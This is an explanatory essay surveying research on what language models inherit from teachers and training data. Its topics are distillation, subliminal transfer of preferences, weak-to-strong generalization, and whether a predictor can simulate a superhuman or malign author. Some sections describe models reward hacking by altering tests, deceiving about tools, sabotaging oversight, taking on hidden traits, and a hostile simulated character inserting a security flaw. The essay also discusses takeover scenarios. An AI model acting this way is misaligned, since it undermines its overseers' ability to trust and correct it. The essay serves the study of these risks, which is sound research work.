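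Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the student's predictions on the teacher's text before training. They add up the rank of each token among the student's predictions and divide by the student's total cross-entropy loss on the text. A low ratio means that the teacher often chooses tokens that the student considers improbable but still ranks near the top. This ratio predicted the students' final scores well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. A student learns little from reasoning that closely resembles its own, but it also has difficulty learning from reasoning that is very unfamiliar.

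Kajitsuka and colleagues think other researchers have overstated the problem. Earlier comparisons kept only the problems that both a weak and a strong teacher had solved, which removed one of the strong teacher's main advantages, its larger supply of correct examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues restored those examples and tested students on logic and language puzzles. When two teachers differed greatly in skill, the stronger teacher's students did as well as the weaker teacher's or better. When the teachers were closer in skill, the results varied by task, and most came from single runs on small test sets.

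They also found that in most of their mathematics comparisons, students that had already been through assistant training scored lower after distillation than before. A student's low score may therefore reflect lost abilities as well as a failure to inherit new ones.

The student model's own ability also limits what it gains from imitation. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models of several sizes on the same examples of reasoning. The stronger models improved on mathematics, science and programming. The weaker ones wrote longer responses but gained little, and sometimes got worse, even on mathematics. This matches the 2023 pattern, with the length of the reasoning as the copied style.

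*TeacherGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to bring the teacher's reasoning closer to what the student can predict. It reports that the resulting students do better on a range of reasoning tests.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

A strong model can also learn from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained strong pretrained models on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and the students generally outperformed their supervisors. One can express the result as the share of a gap that the student closes:

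(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

When a student model exceeds its supervisor, the extra skill comes from pretraining, which has already given the student relevant knowledge. The supervisor's answers mainly indicate which task to do. A student can therefore exceed its supervisor without exceeding the best authors in its pretraining data.

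*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a student model outperforms the supervisor it learns from, with supporting experiments on language models and smaller networks. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 6. Intuitively, a student that cannot easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes disagrees with the supervisor mostly where the supervisor is wrong. But with too much training, the student learns the mistakes too. The supervisor must also be fairly accurate and well calibrated.

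A student model can be larger than its teachers and still be weaker. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a student with 14 billion parameters learned from teachers with 4 and 8 billion and still performed worse than both. The teachers had already been through reasoning training, and the student had not.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Distillation might pass on a teacher's aims along with its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A second copy of the model, trained only on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted broader misalignment in this way.

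van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open models. They removed any output that was not a properly formatted list of numbers and trained each student on 10,000 lists. A control student trained on lists from the same model without the special prompt, so that any effect of number training itself would appear in both. With a Qwen model and a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of responses and the control in about 0.06%. The lists themselves looked alike: a simple classifier could barely tell lists written under an animal prompt from control lists.

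The effect was uneven. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, some animals became less popular after training, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect. The effect was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight further tasks, but in one of them, summarizing text, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time while a preference for giraffes never did.

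Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters equal the base model's plus a small change Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the parameters. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small gradient step on the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from a different base, Δ need not correspond to a meaningful change in its network.

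The calculation covers a single step and allows an overlap close to zero, so it does not guarantee a visible effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how fragile the effect is in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of responses when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in at most 13.1% when they removed the prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

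The shared-base condition may also have exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that favourable attitudes towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin transferred between model families. These experiments used normal-looking text instead of numbers, so the text might have carried faint clues about the attitude that any model could learn from.

In most of this research, the teacher gets its preference from a prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which students showed a trait more weakly when the teacher had acquired it by fine-tuning, which is closer to how a real teacher would get its aims. Naming a favourite animal also takes no skill or planning. The experiments are evidence that a student's tendencies can change without visible demonstration, but they don't show a student pursuing a hidden goal effectively.

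### Reward hacking and weaker refusals

Training on visible demonstrations can spread more worrying tendencies. In a reward hacking experiment reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that altered the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. They then tested the model for deception about its tools, sabotage of oversight and invented answers to impossible questions, and concluded that the training had caused some misaligned behaviour. As with training on insecure code, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who gives such answers.

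In distillation, the usual filter on the teacher's outputs checks only the final result. If reinforcement learning has trained the teacher to cheat on tests, outputs in which it cheats successfully pass the filter and become training examples for the student.

Training on harmless material can also make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, as Ren and colleagues found with mathematical reasoning. The models' reasoning included justifications for complying, such as that the request was educational. The increase in compliance was much smaller when the training data contained the solutions without the reasoning, which suggests that the copied way of reasoning caused it, not the mathematics.

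### AI-written text in pretraining data

A model can learn from other AI systems even when nobody intends it to. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 only on web pages and e-books, adding no synthetic text. But it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that the base model may have learned from them. Recent base models are therefore less reliable evidence than older ones of what a predictor inherits from people.

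When reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, it might only be strengthening reasoning that the base model had copied from AI-written pages. To check this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce some reasoning skill without earlier reasoning models to copy, though 22.3% is far below R1's score.

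Pretraining text may influence aims as well as skills. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models in which researchers removed discussion of AI from the training text or added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The added documents changed how the models answered questions about what an AI should do, including on subjects the documents did not cover. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The experiments measured which character the model produces when the prompt describes an AI, but not how capably that character would act.

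### The teacher's search or its results

To separate the effects of the teacher's search from those of its results, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on different datasets of a teacher's work. One contained the full reasoning and solutions for about 20,000 mathematics problems. Another kept the step-by-step solutions but removed the reasoning that led to them. A third contained reasoning about the arithmetic game Countdown and no competition mathematics.

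| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Mathematics, solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Countdown, with reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% |

Training on the solutions alone raised the student's AIME score by 2.3 points, while training on the full reasoning raised it by 51.3. Training on reasoning from the game Countdown raised it by 27 points. The student can't have achieved this by copying results, because Countdown solutions are useless for AIME problems. It must have learned something about the procedure, such as checking a step or abandoning an unpromising approach.

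Qwen3-14B may already have been pretrained on similar reasoning, in which case training on Countdown might only have made it use a known procedure more often. Demonstrations of search without mathematics did little for InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model. Its AIME score rose from 1.7% to 2.3% after training on Countdown, but reached 16.7% after training on the mathematical reasoning.

The course of training also suggests that students learn to imitate the appearance of search before they can search effectively. Early on, they wrote very long responses and often persisted with unproductive approaches, while their scores on several tests fell. With more training, their responses became shorter, correct ones included more checking, and the scores rose above their starting level. Ren and colleagues did not alter individual steps to see whether the answers changed, so some of the written reasoning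 may still have no effect on the answer.

On this evidence, a student inherits both the search and its results, but on hard problems most of the benefit comes from the search. The student's written reasoning lets it examine and reject options on problems the teacher never saw. The results help it choose which options to try. The 24-point gap on AIME between mathematical and Countdown reasoning is a rough measure of how much the subject matter of the examples adds.

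## Predicting an author more capable than any in the data

In the cases so far, the predictor imitated agents that appeared in its training data, such as a schoolchild, a chess engine or another language model. Suppose instead that a predictor has to continue a text it attributes to an author more capable than any in its training data. The text might be the first half of a proof that no mathematician has been able to complete, or the record of a chess game that lists White's rating as 4000. No training example shows how such a text continues, so this case is a thought experiment. The predictor might write what the best author in its data would write, or work out what a better author would write.

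### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can require more than human ability. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer can choose 53 and 61, multiply them and put 3,233 at the start of the line. A predictor gets 3,233 first and has to find the factors.

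If the writer uses two 300-digit primes, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime in each line, while one that can has a loss of at most 1 bit, because it only has to guess which prime comes first. Yudkowsky's point is that a model can keep lowering its loss after it has matched the ability of the person who wrote the text. He does not expect language models to factor numbers of this size.

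Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate those results from the paper's description of the method. A reporter writes down what happened that day, which perhaps nobody could have forecast.

In these examples, the next words depend on something other than the author's skill, such as arithmetic, a measurement or the day's events. Chess moves are different because they depend on what the player can see. If no player in the data would notice a winning combination, knowing about it does not help a model predict their moves, though it may help predict the result at the end of the record. The loss therefore rewards superhuman knowledge in only some parts of a text.

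Janus, who introduced the distinction between simulators and simulacra, argued more broadly in 2022 that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by what can be inferred from all its trajectories about how the world works, rather than by the most capable trajectory, though extracting this knowledge may be hard. For example, one recorded walker might go from the station to the market in 5 minutes and another from the market to the harbour in 6, while the only person who walked from the station to the harbour took 30. A model could learn from these records that there is an 11-minute route, which nobody walked in full, but an exact predictor of someone walking from the station to the harbour would still predict a 30-minute walk.

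### Ability that the output does not show

Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays that person, but she isn't necessarily as prone to error herself. The chess model Maia-2 similarly blundered at low rating settings in positions it could solve at high ones.

A courier sketches 16 random routes and drives the fastest. A predictor that could foresee which 16 routes the courier will sketch would have a lower loss than one that knows only the courier's method, but both would produce routes that carry about 4 bits of optimization pressure.

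A person can write a list of large numbers and their prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A predictor that can factor large numbers could write a list that looks the same. But if a user typed in someone else's number and let the predictor finish the line, the output would contain factors that no author in the data could have found. The predictor can therefore produce superhuman output while predicting an ordinary author, provided that the user can pose the problem as a text whose continuation contains the answer.

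Tom Shlomi made a similar argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Texts often describe an outcome before its causes. If the chess records in the training data named the winner before the moves, he argued, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when the prompt named its side as the winner. Another commenter, titotal, thought that a model trained only on human games would mainly learn to model the psychology of players such as Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to Stockfish.

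The three-card game gives a reason to doubt Shlomi's version, because conditioning on a win does not always favour the best opening. A further problem in chess is that a record naming White as the winner is also evidence that Black will blunder, so the model may choose moves that win only against the mistakes it predicts.

### What the task demands and what models learn

Jan Kulveit, also replying to the essay, agrees that prediction is not capped at human ability. But he objects to Yudkowsky's comparison between a model's task and a person's, because human brains also work partly by reducing errors in predicting what their senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider needed a predictive model of an enormous number of particle collisions. Neither brains nor language models can predict perfectly,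 so Kulveit would compare how each uses its limited resources. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly compares language models to people, who predict the next item of sense data.

Kulveit's argument weakens the inference that a model is capable because its task is demanding. We learn little about people who try to predict lottery numbers from how hard the task is. A model with limited capacity may also gain little from predicting human errors in the way the actress does. Kulveit suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that caused it, and that random errors are usually not worth the effort of predicting.

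The comparison is limited because people can act to change what they sense, whereas a model's predictions do not change its training documents. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023) treats language models as atypical examples of active inference, a theory in which agents reduce prediction errors both by revising their beliefs and by acting on the world. The paper gives reasons to expect that models will soon be able to influence their own inputs, and lists as one possible consequence a drive to make the world more predictable. Such a drive would belong to the network, not to any author it predicts.

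In his reply, Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would write, or by reproducing the person's reasoning as it predicts the text. To test this, a researcher could ask a model directly how a news story will end, then have it predict what a person would write while reasoning through the question step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from repeating human reasoning steps. In 2023 Christiano thought each method was better in some respects, but that copying human reasoning was generally more useful for economically relevant work. The later finding that students gain far more from a teacher's reasoning than from its solutions fits this view, although those teachers were AI systems.

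Christiano expects that in the limit a model would develop capabilities because they help it predict, and would have almost no need to copy human steps. But he also expects AI to transform society well before that limit. He illustrates the difference between the limit and earlier models with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games, as random play would, is no evidence that a player can do so.

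The superhuman character a model produces would depend on what the model has learned. If it mostly repeats human reasoning steps, the character would reason as people do, perhaps with fewer errors and for longer. If it has learned things that the people who wrote its training data didn't know, attributing a text to a stronger author could lead the model to use that knowledge in its output.

### A bound for a cautious imitator

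The formal argument for a ceiling on an imitator's capability comes from a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2021 about their cautious imitator. The theorem applies here because a demonstrator in control would be extremely unlikely to achieve a feat beyond every demonstrator's ability.

At each step, the imitator considers how probable each candidate model of the demonstrator is, given what the demonstrator has done. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. If it keeps two models, and one predicts "left" with 90% probability and "right" with 10% while the other predicts the reverse, the imitator goes left 10% of the time, goes right 10% of the time, and asks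 the demonstrator the remaining 80% of the time.

Let p be the probability that some bad event occurs within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let w be the probability that the imitator initially gave to the true model of the demonstrator, and |A| the number of possible actions. The theorem states that the probability of the event under the imitator, with the true model among the kept ones throughout, is at most

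t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³,

where s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³. The probability that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w. As p approaches zero the bound does too, but very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/(log 1/p)³.

The travel agency simulation shows how slowly the bound on bad events falls as p shrinks. The simulation had 17 possible actions, 531,441 candidate models, 32,768 steps and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the candidates start out equally probable, the imitator has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of ever dropping the true model. But the bound on bad events falls below 100% only when p is smaller than 1 divided by a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits, so this guarantee doesn't explain the imitator's good record in the simulation.

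The theorem requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates and α to be well below w, which the designers have to estimate. The world and the demonstrator must also respond to an action in the same way whoever took it, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Unlike earlier theory on imitation, the theorem does not assume that the imitator can start again after a mistake.

This result depends on queries to the demonstrator. A separate theorem shows that the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is at most s, so queries become rarer over time, though they may never stop. When the kept models disagree about an unfamiliar situation, the imitator usually hands the decision to a real demonstrator, whose ability limits what happens. A language model has no demonstrator to query and must spread its probability over possible continuations.

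The cautious imitator also learns about the demonstrator only from the demonstrator's own actions, so if it happens to make several brilliant moves itself, it doesn't raise its estimate of the demonstrator's skill. A language model conditions on its own output as part of the document, so a passage that is good by chance can raise its estimate of the author's skill.

The two systems also treat a prompt differently. Given half of a brilliant proof, the cautious imitator does what the demonstrator would do after being shown it, while a language model treats the half-proof as the author's own work and therefore as evidence of the author's ability. Even exact prediction does not limit how capable the output can be if the opening is rare enough. If an opening appears in one of every trillion documents, and the same opening followed by a brilliant continuation appears in one of every ten trillion,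 the continuation has a 10% probability once a user has typed the opening.

### Who the predictor takes the author to be

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that collects documents from the world and puts them in the training data. Given the start of a document, a good predictor infers what state of the world could have produced it. If no living person could plausibly have written the document, one explanation is that an AI system did.

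The main example is a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. Such a solution is very unlikely to appear now, so a model that is given one might infer that something strange has happened, for instance that a malign superintelligence has tricked everyone. The model could infer this even if its data contained no text by such a system.

When a document claims a superhuman author, a more ordinary explanation is that somebody made the claim up. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 documents that open with such a claim are science fiction. A predictor that sees only the claim should mostly continue as a novelist would. Suppose the document then gives a correct proof of a famous conjecture, which half of the superhuman authors would include but only one novelist in ten million could. The odds are then about 5,000 to 1 in favour of a superhuman author, but the predictor gains this evidence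 only if it recognizes that the proof is correct.

Tests on early models suggest that they favoured present-day authors. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write from a present-day perspective even when told to write a text from the future. An older OpenAI model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The results were erratic, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and the researchers treat the evidence as preliminary. If a model predicts only authors who could exist now, a user can't elicit superhuman abilities that no such author plausibly has.

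Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model trained on human writing would have little reason to infer a superhuman author, because the true explanation of its data is that people wrote it. Even if the text is set up as a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world, the author is still a human novelist, who doesn't know how to take over the world and can describe the plan only in outline. More generally, no human has gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very badly.

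Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument they attribute to Krueger, that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a model may learn the first from examples of the second. They answer that the model has to predict all of its data, most of which is plainly not optimal. A rule that uses human planning in most contexts and optimal planning in a few would be more complicated than human planning alone. They add that even very careful human work is easy to tell apart from planning that would involve seizing the world's resources just to be sure of success.

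This reply is strongest when people wrote all the training data. Web pages now include text by AI systems, as DeepSeek noticed when it trained the base model behind R1. A predictor trained on documents from several generations of AI systems would see examples of non-human authors and could learn that later ones tend to be more capable. Inferring an author somewhat more capable than the latest would then be fairly ordinary.

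### How capable the character could be

A predictor that infers a superhuman author must still work out what that author would write. In chess, for example, a predictor might be certain that White always plays the best move but uncertain which of three moves is best, giving them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. It would then predict White's move with those same probabilities. If they are well calibrated and the software always takes the most likely move, the simulated player finds the best move 70% of the time. If the software samples at temperature 1, the simulated player finds it only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A demonstrator who finds the best move in 60% of such positions would be weaker than the player simulated by taking the most likely move, but stronger than the one simulated by sampling.

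A rating of 4000 in the game record thus removes errors that the predictor would otherwise reproduce, but it can't supply judgement that the predictor lacks. Janus similarly proposed that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to its own, which Hubinger and colleagues consider basically right. The predictor's judgement could exceed its demonstrators' if, for example, it learned from the results of their games as well as their moves. But the measured gains of the low-temperature chess models came from removing individual players' errors, which doesn't require inferring a stronger player.

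A predictor may lack the computation to use what it has learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe showing a model a researcher starting a project and asking it to predict what an observer would see a year later. The prediction depends on a year of work that isn't in the text. If the model writes the final report immediately, it has to make up for that work with a fixed number of layers per token. If it writes the researcher's notes first, it can do some of the work step by step, like the models trained on records of search. But the model still has to be able to produce each note, and a mistake in one becomes evidence, for its later predictions, that the researcher is less careful.

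A chess experiment could vary these factors separately. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on games by players rated below 1500, with the ratings as an input, then set that input to 2500 and have the networks play matches. Comparing these results with those for an input of 1500 at the same temperature would separate the effect of the inferred player from the effect of voting. Comparing network sizes would test the effect of the predictor's ability, and running some layers repeatedly before each move would test the effect of extra computation.

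A character can be dangerous even if it is less capable than its supposed author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and that the same applies to an AI of human ability. Aims are often easier to infer than methods. A few paragraphs may be enough to suggest that an author is hostile, and a predictor could then continue the text with hostile aims and whatever skill it has. Cohen and Hutter's point that a human author has no working plan for taking over the world would still apply to a character of human ability, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. For example, such a character with access to a company's code would need only an ordinary programmer's skill to insert a security flaw.
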